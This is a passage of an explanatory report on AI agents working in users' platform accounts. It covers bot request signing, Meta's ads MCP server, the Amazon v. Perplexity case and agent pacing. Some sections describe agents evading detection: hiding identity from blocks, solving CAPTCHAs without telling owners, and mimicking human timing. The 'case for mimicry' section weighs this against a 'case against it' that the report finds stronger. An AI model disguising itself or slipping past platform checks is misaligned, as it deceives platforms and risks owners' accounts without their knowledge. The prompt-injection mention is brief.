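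### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for identifying automated software to websites. Bots often give a name in the User-Agent header, a line of text in each request, but anyone can copy the name. Operators can also publish the IP addresses they use, but a dedicated set is expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier use. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes using a digital signature instead.

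A digital signature depends on a pair of linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce a signature for a piece of text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has changed the text since. In Web Bot Auth, the process usually goes like this:

1. The agent's operator makes a key pair.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
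3. For each request, the agent signs chosen parts of the request with the private key. It follows RFC 9421, an existing internet standard for signing web requests.
4. The agent sends the request with three extra headers. One contains the signature, one lists the signed parts, and one, called Signature-Agent, gives the address where the site can find the directory.
5. The site fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, and uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the signature hasn't expired.

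Suppose an invented company called Potbot hosts the pottery shop's agent. At 14:13:20 on 21 September 2026, the agent sends a marketplace a new price for a blue mug, and signs these parts of the request:

| Signed part | Value | What signing it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Method | POST (send data) | Using the signature for another type of request, such as a deletion |
| Site | market.example | Using it on another site |
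| Path | /listings/42 | Using it on another listing |
| Signature-Agent | https://potbot.example | Presenting it as another operator's signature |
| Created | 1790000000 (14:13:20) | Changing the start time |
| Expires | 1790000300 (14:18:20) | Using it after five minutes |
| Key ID | k7Qe (shortened) | Swapping in another key's ID |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Using it for another purpose |

The marketplace finds the key with that ID in Potbot's directory, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks that text against the signature. A match shows that someone with one of Potbot's private keys signed those parts of the request. A copy of the request sent at 14:20 would fail because the signature had expired, and a copy redirected to listing 43 would fail because the rebuilt text would be different.

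The signature does not protect the new price, because the price is in the body of the request and the agent signed only the headers and address. Someone who captured the whole request, including the shop's login cookie, could change the price and reuse the signature until 14:18:20. To prevent this, the agent would have to add a digest, a short code computed from the body, and sign that too. Meunier and Major make the digest optional, partly because most automated requests only fetch pages.

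An agent can sign much less than this one did and still comply with the draft standard. If this agent had left out the method and path, its signature would have worked for any request to the marketplace until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, so a careless operator could leave a captured signature usable for a full day.

A fraudster could put Potbot's address in his Signature-Agent header, but he couldn't produce a signature that matched a key in Potbot's directory. But the marketplace has to check the key and the address together. If it had stored the fraudster's key on an earlier visit and looked up keys by ID alone, it would accept his signature and attribute the request to Potbot.

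If Potbot's directory goes offline, sites whose stored copies have expired can no longer check its signatures, and requests from all of Potbot's customers may become unverified at the same time. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an unverified request as one signal among others instead of as a forgery. During the outage, the pottery shop's agent could look like an unknown bot while its log recorded successes as usual.

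### The state of the standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has not finished Web Bot Auth. It set up a working group for it on 23 October 2025. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, set a deadline of April 2026 for submitting the specifications to the IETF's steering group for approval. The working group instead adopted Meunier and Major's draft as version 00 on 1 September 2026, about four months after that deadline. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

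Companies began signing agents' requests before the standard was finished. In 2025, OpenAI documented that ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, and Amazon offered signing as a preview feature of AgentCore Browser, its hosted browser for agents. Cloudflare began accepting signatures as a way for bots to identify themselves to the sites it protects. The Signature-Agent header has since changed from a plain address to a labelled list, but Meunier and Major let sites accept the older form because some software still sends it.

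A platform may not use an agent's signature when it scores accounts, even if a company such as Cloudflare accepts that signature. Cloudflare may check the signature before the request reaches the platform. To use the result, the platform would have to receive it, store it with the account and decide how much weight to give it. An agent could therefore pass Cloudflare's filter because of its signature and still raise its user's risk score.

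Signing is also easier for agents that run on the operator's servers, where the operator can keep the private key. If an agent runs on the user's computer, the operator can't safely include a shared private key in the software, because a user could extract it and sign anything in the operator's name. The operator could have its servers sign each request, or give every installation its own key. But a key that belongs to one person would help sites track that person, and Meunier and Major warn against this.

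Signing is probably easiest for hosted agents, but sites need it least for them because they are already easier to recognise than agents on a user's own computer. Signing also offers little to an agent that uses an official API. The working group covers websites meant for people and excludes APIs, and a developer normally identifies itself to an API anyway.

### What an operator can declare

A site can learn little about an agent's purpose from the address in its signature. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators publish a "card" describing their agent. The card can include the operator's contact details, the agent's purpose and its expected request rate. It can also explain how a site can slow the agent down, for example by returning a "too many requests" error. A registry is a list of these cards or of key directories,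 which a site can use to learn about agents before they arrive.

Version 04 of the registry draft, dated 27 October 2026, is still a proposal by three individuals, and the working group has not adopted it. The format for an operator's expected request rate is also unsettled. The draft's sample card uses "avg=10rps;max=100rps", meaning an average of 10 requests a second and a maximum of 100.

An expected rate could help a site tell a busy but honest operator from an attack. It would help little in judging an individual account, because it describes the operator's software as a whole. The pottery shop's agent made about 4,000 requests in a month, or one every 11 minutes. If Potbot's card listed an average of 10 a second, the shop's share would be too small to notice, and the marketplace couldn't tell from the card whether 20 changes a day to one shop were normal.

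The card's field for what triggers a request has a similar problem. Guerreiro and colleagues allow two values, "fetcher" for requests that a user initiates and "crawler" for autonomous scanning. An agent that moves an advertising budget overnight, under an instruction its user gave two weeks earlier, doesn't clearly fit either. The operator also supplies all of this information, so a site would still have to compare the card with what the agent does.

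### Consent and payment

A valid signature doesn't show that the account holder agreed to the request. Suppose a thief steals the shop owner's marketplace password and tells his own Potbot agent to log in and empty her shop. The marketplace would receive a valid Potbot signature, just as it did from her own agent. The working group's charter excludes authenticating the user, and Meunier and Major leave delegation to other standards.

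Several signatures on one request don't solve the problem either. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser run by someone else. The agent signs the request, and the browser then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The site can verify that both handled the request, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it.

OAuth is better evidence of consent, because the user approves the tool's connection on the platform's own page and the platform then issues a token to that tool. Payment companies have built further checks for purchases. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth but adds information that helps a merchant recognise the customer and process the payment.

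This information helps a merchant decide whether to accept an order, but a valid payment doesn't guarantee good account standing. A ticket seller could accept every payment from a customer's agent and still close the customer's account because the agent bought 60 tickets for one concert.

### Meta's channel for advertising agents

Some platforms give agents their own connection, so an agent doesn't have to operate a website made for people. Meta has an advertising server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. Levitan and Patel (2026), in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*, announced on 16 July that any developer with a Meta app could connect an agent to the server. The agent can create, edit and delete ads, manage audiences and product catalogues, run tests and read performance reports. Developers who manage data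 for other businesses have to submit their app for review.

This arrangement gives the owner much more control than an agent in her browser does. The agent connects with its own token, usually obtained through OAuth. Meta's general page about its MCP servers describes separate permissions for reading and making changes, and users can revoke access at any time. The pottery shop's owner could therefore disconnect the agent without losing her advertising account. Meta could presumably disconnect it too, if it chose to act against the app instead of the account.

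The owner can also set rules for what an agent may do in each ad account or catalogue, such as letting it read performance data but not change budgets, campaigns or ads. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with read-only access or human approval, and allowing more as trust grows. Until July, advertisers had to set these rules for one account or catalogue at a time. A company that manages hundreds of accounts can now set them through Meta's Marketing API as soon as each customer connects.

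These rules would prevent some disasters, such as an agent raising a budget and spending a year's money overnight. But the announcement's examples restrict kinds of action, and none limits how many ads an agent may copy in a day. In the invented account, 20 ordinary changes a day pushed the risk score over the threshold. The owner could require approval for each change, but she would have to judge them without knowing which ones, if any, were making Meta suspicious. After two weeks without trouble, she might well start approving them without much thought.

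An official channel helps most against bans for breaking an access rule, such as Google's. An advertiser who uses Meta's own server is much less likely to break one by accident, but she still has to check that Meta supports her agent. When Meta last updated its general page in June, the supported programs included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Codex and Cursor, and Meta said that others would not work yet.

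The channel may also help with sudden bursts of activity, if Meta slows the agent down with an error. It helps least with a slow build-up, because the announcement describes no way for the agent to see the account's standing. The server has a "signal diagnostics" function, but it covers the data an advertiser sends to Meta to measure its ads, not the risk signals that platforms use to score accounts.

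Levitan and Patel don't promise that accounts using the server will be safe from enforcement. Meta makes users responsible for their agents' compliance with its Platform Terms. It also warns of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page or in a document lead an agent to misuse its permissions. Such an agent could break a rule in the user's name even though its connection was approved. Meta advises users to review their connected servers every few months, which would have been too late for the pottery shop, which lost its account on day 31.

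### Why a signature can make blocking easier

A site that has verified an agent's address can use it to allow, rate-limit or block the agent. Blocking by address is more precise than blocking with a detector, which also flags some people. If 600 of a site's 1,000 agent sessions carried signatures, the site could block those 600 without turning away anyone browsing by hand.

The other 400 sessions would be harder to stop, because the site would still need the detector. A site that dislikes agents but fears losing customers might therefore block only the agents that identify themselves. Meunier and Major say their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, since most requests are unsigned and a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender. This is fair to people who browse by hand, but it also lets an agent avoid a block on its signature by not signing.

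Engineers raised related objections at the working group's November 2025 meeting in Montréal, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Alissa Cooper suggested that sites care about a bot's behaviour and that identity is a poor stand-in for it. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer group whose bot checks what price an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it a different price or block it. He also thought the overall effect might be to give well-resourced companies preferential access.

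Thibault Meunier, who co-wrote the draft, replied that he also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet, since their traffic patterns differ from people's. Signatures could help with this if sites used them mainly to admit agents that they now block by mistake. For example, a site that blocks all traffic from data centres could make an exception for Potbot. Much depends on whether site operators want agents at all, which a signature can't change.

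The working group is also considering an alternative that doesn't identify each bot. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) responds to the worry that sites could use identities to monitor, restrict or block particular bots, which could harm the open web. The IETF's (2026) agenda for a July meeting gave this proposal and the signature draft 40 minutes each, so the question was still open less than two months before the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft. An anonymous scheme could protect an unpopular operator from being blocked, but would also make it harder for a good operator to build a reputation.

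### Sharing a reputation with strangers

A signature identifies the operator's software, so a user may share a reputation with all of that operator's other customers. Suppose the marketplace allows Potbot 10,000 requests an hour, and one customer's agent uses 9,000 of them to copy competitors' prices. Potbot's thousands of other customers must then share the remaining 1,000. If the marketplace responds by blocking Potbot's address, their agents lose access too.

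John Levine pointed out at the Montréal meeting that something similar happens in email. Mail providers have spent about three decades working out how to judge senders, and the results are still imperfect. A new operator would have a further disadvantage because its address would have no history, even if its signatures were valid. Mark Nottingham warned at the same meeting that this could concentrate the market, since established bots would build up reputations.

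The operator could limit the damage by giving different products separate keys and directories. It could go further and separate cautious customers from aggressive ones, but someone would have to decide which were which. At the extreme, each customer would have their own address and record. This would be fairer to the pottery shop, but the marketplace and any other site the agent visited could then track that customer's agent over time.

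A stolen private key would also damage the shared record. Meunier and Major's draft provides no way to cancel a key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but sites may keep accepting it until their stored copies expire, which takes a day in the draft's example. During that time, sites would attribute the thief's requests to the operator.

### Keeping separate records for the agent and its principal

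The best argument for signing is that it could let a platform distinguish the agent's conduct from the user's. When an agent works in the user's browser without identifying itself, the platform may see only a sudden change in the account's activity. If the agent signed its requests, the platform could keep separate records of what the user and the agent each do.

Suppose the owner of the invented account keeps making her 5 changes a day while a signed agent makes another 20, and the platform scores the two separately. The agent's score starts at zero and crosses the threshold of 300 on day 28, while the owner's stays at 100. The platform could then shut out the agent and leave the account open. A single combined score would cross the threshold on day 14, and the owner would lose the account.

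Separate records would also help after a penalty. The platform could tell the owner that the agent caused the penalty without disclosing the threshold, and she could then replace the agent or slow it down. She still wouldn't know which of the agent's actions led to it, but she wouldn't have to wonder whether her own changes were to blame.

A platform could also use signed traffic to correct a model that overestimates how often automated accounts are abusive. If it found that only 1 per cent of accounts with signed agents were abusive, for example, it could stop penalising those accounts merely for looking automated. The figure would apply only to agents that sign, because an abusive operator can switch to a new address or not sign at all.

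These gains depend on the platform choosing to keep separate records for the agent and its owner. The signature draft doesn't require this, and Meta's announcement doesn't mention it. A platform could just as easily record the signature as another fact about the owner's account. Even if it kept separate records, it could hold the owner responsible for both because she chose the agent.

Signing requests harms the user most on platforms that forbid agents altogether, because the signature gives the platform near-certain evidence that someone used forbidden software in the account. Detection alone would only have given it grounds for suspicion. The agent's operator can either stay off such a platform or send the agent without identifying it, and doing the latter has already led to a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity.

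## Whether a platform may shut out a user's agent: Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet came out in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and it repeated the objection after the Assistant began shopping there. According to the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to identify the Assistant in the browser's User-Agent string, a label Amazon could have used to block it.

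Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026).

The case has depended heavily on how Comet works. Suppose the pottery shop's owner asks the Assistant to buy packing tape on Amazon. Comet runs on her computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction, such as which button to click. Comet then carries it out in her logged-in session. Amazon's servers exchange data with her computer but never directly with Perplexity's servers.

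### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. For its CFAA claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and thereby caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out while the case continued.

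Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco indicated at a hearing that the decision was close. She granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, barring Perplexity's agents from protected areas of the store, according to Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026). She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

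On this view, an agent's developer needs permission from both the user and the platform. The shop owner can let the Assistant use her account, but Amazon still decides whether Perplexity may access its computers.

The idea comes from a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks, and it caused promotional messages to be sent to users' Facebook friends. The Ninth Circuit held it liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. A platform could therefore revoke a company's access even if users had willingly shared their logins. No court had applied this rule to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

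Chesney put her order on hold for a week so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court for a longer pause. The appeals court granted one before the order took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

### Who accesses the site?

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested one analogy, quoted by Stockopedia, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much depended on finding the proper analogy. Someone who borrows the owner's key is the one who enters the building, but an owner who uses a gadget to turn her key enters it herself.

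On 4 August, Tung and the other two judges treated the Assistant as a tool. They reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so they had to decide whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has explained access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but the judges held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

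The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. It applied because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, even though Amazon sought a civil remedy. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. They concluded that Amazon would probably lose on both the federal and the California law, and cancelled the injunction.

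The judges decided the appeal on access, so they did not rule on authorisation, including Chesney's view that a developer needs Amazon's permission as well as the user's. *Power Ventures* also remains good law. The judges noted that the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook.

Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the court's judges. Its request, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, describes a customer who asks the Assistant to "order paper towels" without naming a shop. In this example, Perplexity's system chooses Amazon, uses the customer's stored login and clicks through the pages. Amazon argued that the customer never decided to visit its store, so Perplexity must be the one accessing it.

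This is a good objection, because if the pottery shop's owner had asked only for packing tape, she might be surprised to learn that she had accessed Amazon. But she gave the Assistant a job that required choosing a shop, and it could buy from Amazon only because her login was available. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon and argued that the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, said the decision was legally and technically right because users operate the tool.

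The appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The judges had not decided whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself enters the site, so different facts could lead to a different answer. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, expects courts to examine what each developer does to help its users. In his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he warns that it is currently impossible to see where the line falls, and that the results could be inconsistent and expensive to litigate.

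### The arguments about identification and safety

Amazon argues that agents should identify themselves because a shop can't apply its own rules to agents it can't see. Because Comet's agent carried no label, Amazon had to pay employees to develop tools to detect and block it, and Chesney counted the hours they spent towards the $5,000 loss. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's User-Agent string after Amazon first blocked it. The appeals court mentioned this dispute in a footnote but did not resolve it.

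Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Apple doesn't enter Amazon's computers when Safari does this, and Perplexity argued that the Assistant, like Safari, has no intent apart from the user's. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, whereas the Assistant decides what to click. Perplexity also had a practical reason not to add a label or sign each request, since Amazon had already made clear that it wanted the Assistant out.

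Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to stop customers from using Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025. These interests give it a motive to exaggerate Comet's dangers, but the dangers may still be real.

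The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses had said that the Assistant might not choose the best price, product or delivery method. The judges found this harm much more abstract than the harm in an earlier case, where customs officers had held up goods already promised to new customers. They were also unsure how much customers would hold the Assistant responsible for a worse shopping experience, since they had chosen to use it.

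Amazon cited several researchers to support its security concerns, but Perplexity said that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the problems and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one risk in the expert's statement involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon. The judges accepted that the statement gave some support to Amazon's concerns. They were assessing early evidence for a temporary order, so their decision doesn't establish that the Assistant is safe.

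Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes a later claim by Perplexity's own users that Comet sends the company the full web address of every page they visit, even when they have turned off access to their browsing history and never opened the Assistant. These addresses can contain search terms or account numbers. If the claim is true, Amazon's worries about customers' data are more plausible, but it wouldn't show that Perplexity entered Amazon's computers.

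### A second complaint, and a block on Meta's agent

Amazon returned to the district court on 21 September with an amended complaint. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin adds that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

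*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that by 1 December the judge had cut back the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead. Amazon still has to prove those claims, and the phone version may work differently from the desktop browser that the appeals court considered.

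On 20 September, less than seven weeks after the appeals court's ruling, Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' logins. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can't see their passwords.

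An Amazon spokesperson compared agents like Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison supports Amazon's wish for disclosure, but it fits agents imperfectly because a delivery app takes orders through its own service, while an agent in a user's browser uses that user's existing Amazon account.

### What the ruling leaves open for account holders

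The August ruling protects Perplexity more clearly than it protects Perplexity's users. Perplexity succeeded by persuading the judges that the user was the one accessing Amazon. If so, the user is also the person Amazon would most obviously blame when an agent breaks the store's rules.

In a footnote, the judges expressly left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service, which they described as a private matter between Amazon and its users. Amazon relied on its terms in a notice to people who sent Muse to the store: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use." The notice added that customers had agreed to those conditions, so it described a breach by the customer, even though Meta had built the agent and decided to keep Amazon in the service.

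The opinion doesn't decide whether Amazon may block an agent by technical means, and it mentions Amazon's earlier attempts to block Comet only as background. The judges refused to order Perplexity to stay off Amazon, but they didn't order Amazon to give the Assistant access. A customer whose agent is blocked therefore can't use this ruling to demand access.

The opinion also does not mention penalties against customers' accounts. If Amazon suspended the pottery shop owner's account because the Assistant had used it, her case would depend on her contract with Amazon and on any consumer protection law that applied. She could show that a court had described the Assistant as her tool, but that might help Amazon more than it helped her. If Amazon sent her a notice like the one about Muse, she would at least know to stop. But the ruling does not require Amazon to send one before it penalises an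 account, or to ignore the agent's earlier visits.

Her own position under the CFAA seems safer, but it is not settled. The judges thought Congress probably did not mean to make customers criminals for using the Assistant as Comet's users had. They gave this as a reason for rejecting Amazon's claim against Perplexity, and no customer was a party to the case. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves, over computer access or on other grounds.

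The answer could also change with the type of agent. If Potbot, the invented company that hosts the pottery shop's agent, sent requests from its own servers, it couldn't use Perplexity's argument that its computers never contacted Amazon's. A court might then decide that Potbot had accessed the site and consider whether that access was authorised, a question on which *Power Ventures* favours the platform. The judges stressed that they were applying two laws to one product on the evidence before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. Federal appeals courts elsewhere in the United States don't have to follow the ruling.

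Goldman sees a difficult choice for the law. If websites can use contracts to keep out any software they dislike, people may face legal trouble for ordinary browsing because they didn't check each site's terms. But Amazon had clearly said it didn't want customers to use Comet's agent in its store, and a site needs some power to refuse visitors to stop hostile ones. Goldman expects sites to claim more of that power than they need.

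## Slow, cautious use or imitation of human behaviour

The pottery shop's owner has to decide how her agent should behave inside her account, though neither of them can see the account's risk score. She can limit how much the agent does and how fast (*pacing*), or make its activity look as if a human had produced it (*mimicry*). Both may lower the chance of a penalty, and both usually slow the agent down. Unlike pacing, mimicry works only if it misleads the platform about what happened.

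### How to pace an agent

Before deciding how fast to work, an agent should choose how to connect to the platform. If the platform offers an API or a connection built for agents, the agent should use it, because it can then read the published limits and recognise the errors for exceeding them. If the platform forbids automation altogether, slow automation is still forbidden. The agent can still help outside the platform, for example by drafting messages for the owner to send.

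The agent should find out how active the account was before the agent started using it, and begin at that level. Published limits are a poor starting point because they don't reflect the account's history. If the owner has sent ten messages a day for three months without trouble, she has some evidence that the platform tolerates ten a day, but none that it would tolerate 50. The agent should count each kind of action separately and base its counts on ordinary days. If she once sent 60 messages on the eve of a craft fair, 60 isn't her usual level. A new account has no history, and platforms such as WhatsApp are more suspicious of new accounts, so the agent should do very little at first.

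All the agents and sessions on the account need to share one running count, which must also include what the owner does by hand. Each agent should reserve its place in the count before it acts, rather than just check the count. Otherwise, two agents could both see that the account has used 9 of its 10 messages and both send one, bringing the total to 11. Retries should be counted too, since the platform receives them as further requests. The record should also show when the pace last went up, because two days without trouble at a new level are much less reassuring than two months.

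A rate-limit error often includes how long to wait. A request sent after that wait may succeed, but this doesn't show that the account is in good standing, so the agent should resume more slowly and tell the owner. An unexpected identity check or CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs) is a stronger reason to worry, although platforms also use such checks routinely. Wang and colleagues, who built the FP-Agent detector, note that agents can solve CAPTCHAs using their language models' reasoning. An agent that does this can keep working, but its owner may never hear about the only warning the platform gave.

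After a check or a refusal, every agent on the account should stop instead of trying again. Repeated requests add to the activity that may have caused the trouble, and on GitHub they can lead to a ban. A retry can also repeat an action that already succeeded. If the connection fails just after a message goes out, the agent sees an error, and a second attempt sends the customer a duplicate. The agent should first check whether the original message arrived.

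Finally, the agent should ask the owner before it raises the volume. She doesn't know the threshold either, so she can't say whether 12 messages a day are safe, but she can decide whether the extra sales are worth a risk neither can measure. To decide, she needs to know the current volume, how long it has lasted, the proposed volume and what she could lose. One question per increase is enough. If the agent asked about every message, she might soon approve them all without reading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, warned against encouraging this habit.

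### A month of outreach

Suppose the owner wants to write to 400 gift shops that might sell her pots. She has an account on an invented business network that allows up to 100 automated messages a day through its API. An agent that used the whole allowance would finish in four working days.

For the past three months, she has sent about 10 messages to new contacts each working day. She still writes 2 of the daily messages herself, to people she has met at fairs, so a paced agent starts at 8 a day.

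| Week | Daily limit for the account | Agent's messages that week | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | Nothing unusual |
| 2 | 12 | 50 | The owner approves a small increase |
| 3 | 12, then 0 | 20 | The network asks for an identity check early on Wednesday, and all sending stops |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | The agent resumes at the earlier level |

The owner completes the check that evening but doesn't let the agent continue until Monday. She can't tell whether the increase prompted the check, and she loses little by going back to 10 a day.

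After four weeks, the agent has written to 150 shops. At 8 a day, the other 250 will take 32 more working days, for a total of 52. The owner could have done the whole job by hand in 50, but if each message takes her ten minutes to write, the agent saves her about 67 hours of work.

The delay also costs sales, because the average message goes out almost five weeks later than it would at 100 a day. Suppose 20 shops, spread evenly through the list, each place regular orders that bring in £10 of profit a week. The delay then costs about £950 in profit. If losing the account would cost £10,000, pacing saves more than it costs on average if it lowers the chance of a ban by more than 9.5 percentage points.

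The owner cannot reliably estimate that reduction. If the account matters little to her, or the shops are about to choose their Christmas stock, a faster pace may be a reasonable risk, provided she knows she is taking it.

### How much pacing helps

Pacing reduces an account's risk of penalties that depend on volume. For example, the countermeasures in the 2017 Instagram experiment didn't affect accounts that stayed below the daily threshold. A threshold on a total accumulated over weeks is harder to avoid, because a pace only slightly above the safe rate can lead to a ban long after most owners would have stopped worrying.

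Working slowly doesn't guarantee that an account is safe, because platforms such as WhatsApp and LinkedIn also look for suspicious patterns in accounts with little activity. If the gift shops report the owner's messages as spam, slower sending gives her time to notice the problem but doesn't make the messages more welcome. It also doesn't remove violations from before the agent started using the account, or prevent a penalty for a single message that breaks a serious rule.

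Wang and colleagues measured whether a classifier could recognise agents, not whether platforms banned the accounts. The Instagram researchers varied how the platform responded and let the services choose their own pace. Neither study reports a ban rate for slow or fast agents. Showing how much difference pacing makes on real platforms would require a randomised comparison of the two.

### The case for mimicry

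A platform may punish someone for using lawful help because the help looks automated. Suppose the pottery shop's owner has injured her hands and can't type, so she dictates to her agent. The platform allows agents, but its scoring model counts pasted text as a sign of abuse. Banning her would be a mistake, and an agent that looked more human might prevent it. The disguise would make the platform falsely believe that she typed the text herself, but it would also keep the platform from the more damaging mistake of believing she is a spammer.

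*Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents must learn to behave more like people to keep operating on platforms built for people, and introduces a benchmark for this ability. It cites Doubao Mobile Assistant, an agent that tried to carry out tasks across several phone apps. Its attempts triggered security measures on large platforms such as WeChat, which led to widespread account restrictions.

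Zhu and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest. Many platforms earn money from attention and advertising, and an agent that goes straight to its goal skips the ads. A platform might therefore block a helpful, harmless agent to protect its revenue. Perplexity accused Amazon of much the same thing.

Openness can also put an honest agent at a disadvantage, because a site can easily block an agent that signs its requests, while one that hides may get through. And people don't normally have to tell a website which tools they use. Few shops would expect a customer to say that her password manager filled in the form or that her son helped her write a message.

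### The case against it

An agent that imitates a person sends signals meant to deceive the platform, unlike a password manager, which fills in a form without trying to look like a person typing. The platform may rely on those signals when deciding who gets one of 200 concert tickets or whether a review came from a real customer. Other users may be misled too, such as a shopkeeper who replies to a potter's message at once because she thinks the potter is at the keyboard.

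Imitating human behaviour may also break a rule that the agent would otherwise have followed, such as the rule in Meta's notice to Commslayer's customer against imitating human activity. A platform with such a rule might accept an openly automated reply but penalise one disguised as human.

If a platform discovers that an agent is imitating a human, it may well treat this as evidence of bad intent. Amazon, for example, can immediately deactivate even a healthy account if it suspects an attempt to get around its systems. Imitating human behaviour can therefore make penalties less frequent but more severe.

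Suppose the shop's ads bring in £200 a day, and an undisguised agent has a 10 per cent chance of getting the account suspended for a week. The suspension would cost £1,400, so the expected cost is £140. Disguising the agent cuts the chance of a penalty to 2 per cent, but the penalty becomes a permanent ban that costs £10,000, so the expected cost rises to £200. On these invented figures, the disguise saves money only if the chance of a ban is below 1.4 per cent, and the owner can't find out whether it is.

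The account owner bears the risk when an agent imitates a person, perhaps without knowing about it. A vendor might add this disguise so that its agent completes more tasks. If the platform bans the account, the vendor loses only one customer, but the owner loses her business's advertising. In an appeal, she would say in good faith that she had never tried to deceive anyone, while the platform might have evidence that her software had imitated a person. If the vendor asked her first, she could refuse, but if she agreed, the disguise would still deceive the platform.

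Imitating human behaviour also harms people who never use an agent. As agents come to resemble humans, a platform has to let more agents through or challenge more humans. Zhu and colleagues warn that indiscriminate defences can cause problems such as failed logins for real users, and widespread mimicry would give platforms a reason to build more of them. Mimicry may even make an agent easier to recognise, as it often did in Fayolle and colleagues' tests.

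The case against mimicry is stronger in most situations, mainly because the owner usually has other options. She can use an official channel, ask the platform for permission, or let the agent prepare the work and take the last step herself. The injured owner is worse off if the platform has no channel for agents and never answers her, and her complaint against it may be fair. But an agent that decides by itself to hide its automation risks an account that belongs to someone else.

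### When a delay becomes a disguise

Suppose two agents each send a message every half hour on average. One waits exactly 30 minutes each time, and the other varies its waits because its developer wants the gaps to look human. Over a day, both send the same number of messages and put about the same load on the network. The first agent is only pacing itself, but the second is imitating human behaviour, because the variation in its timing serves only to mislead.

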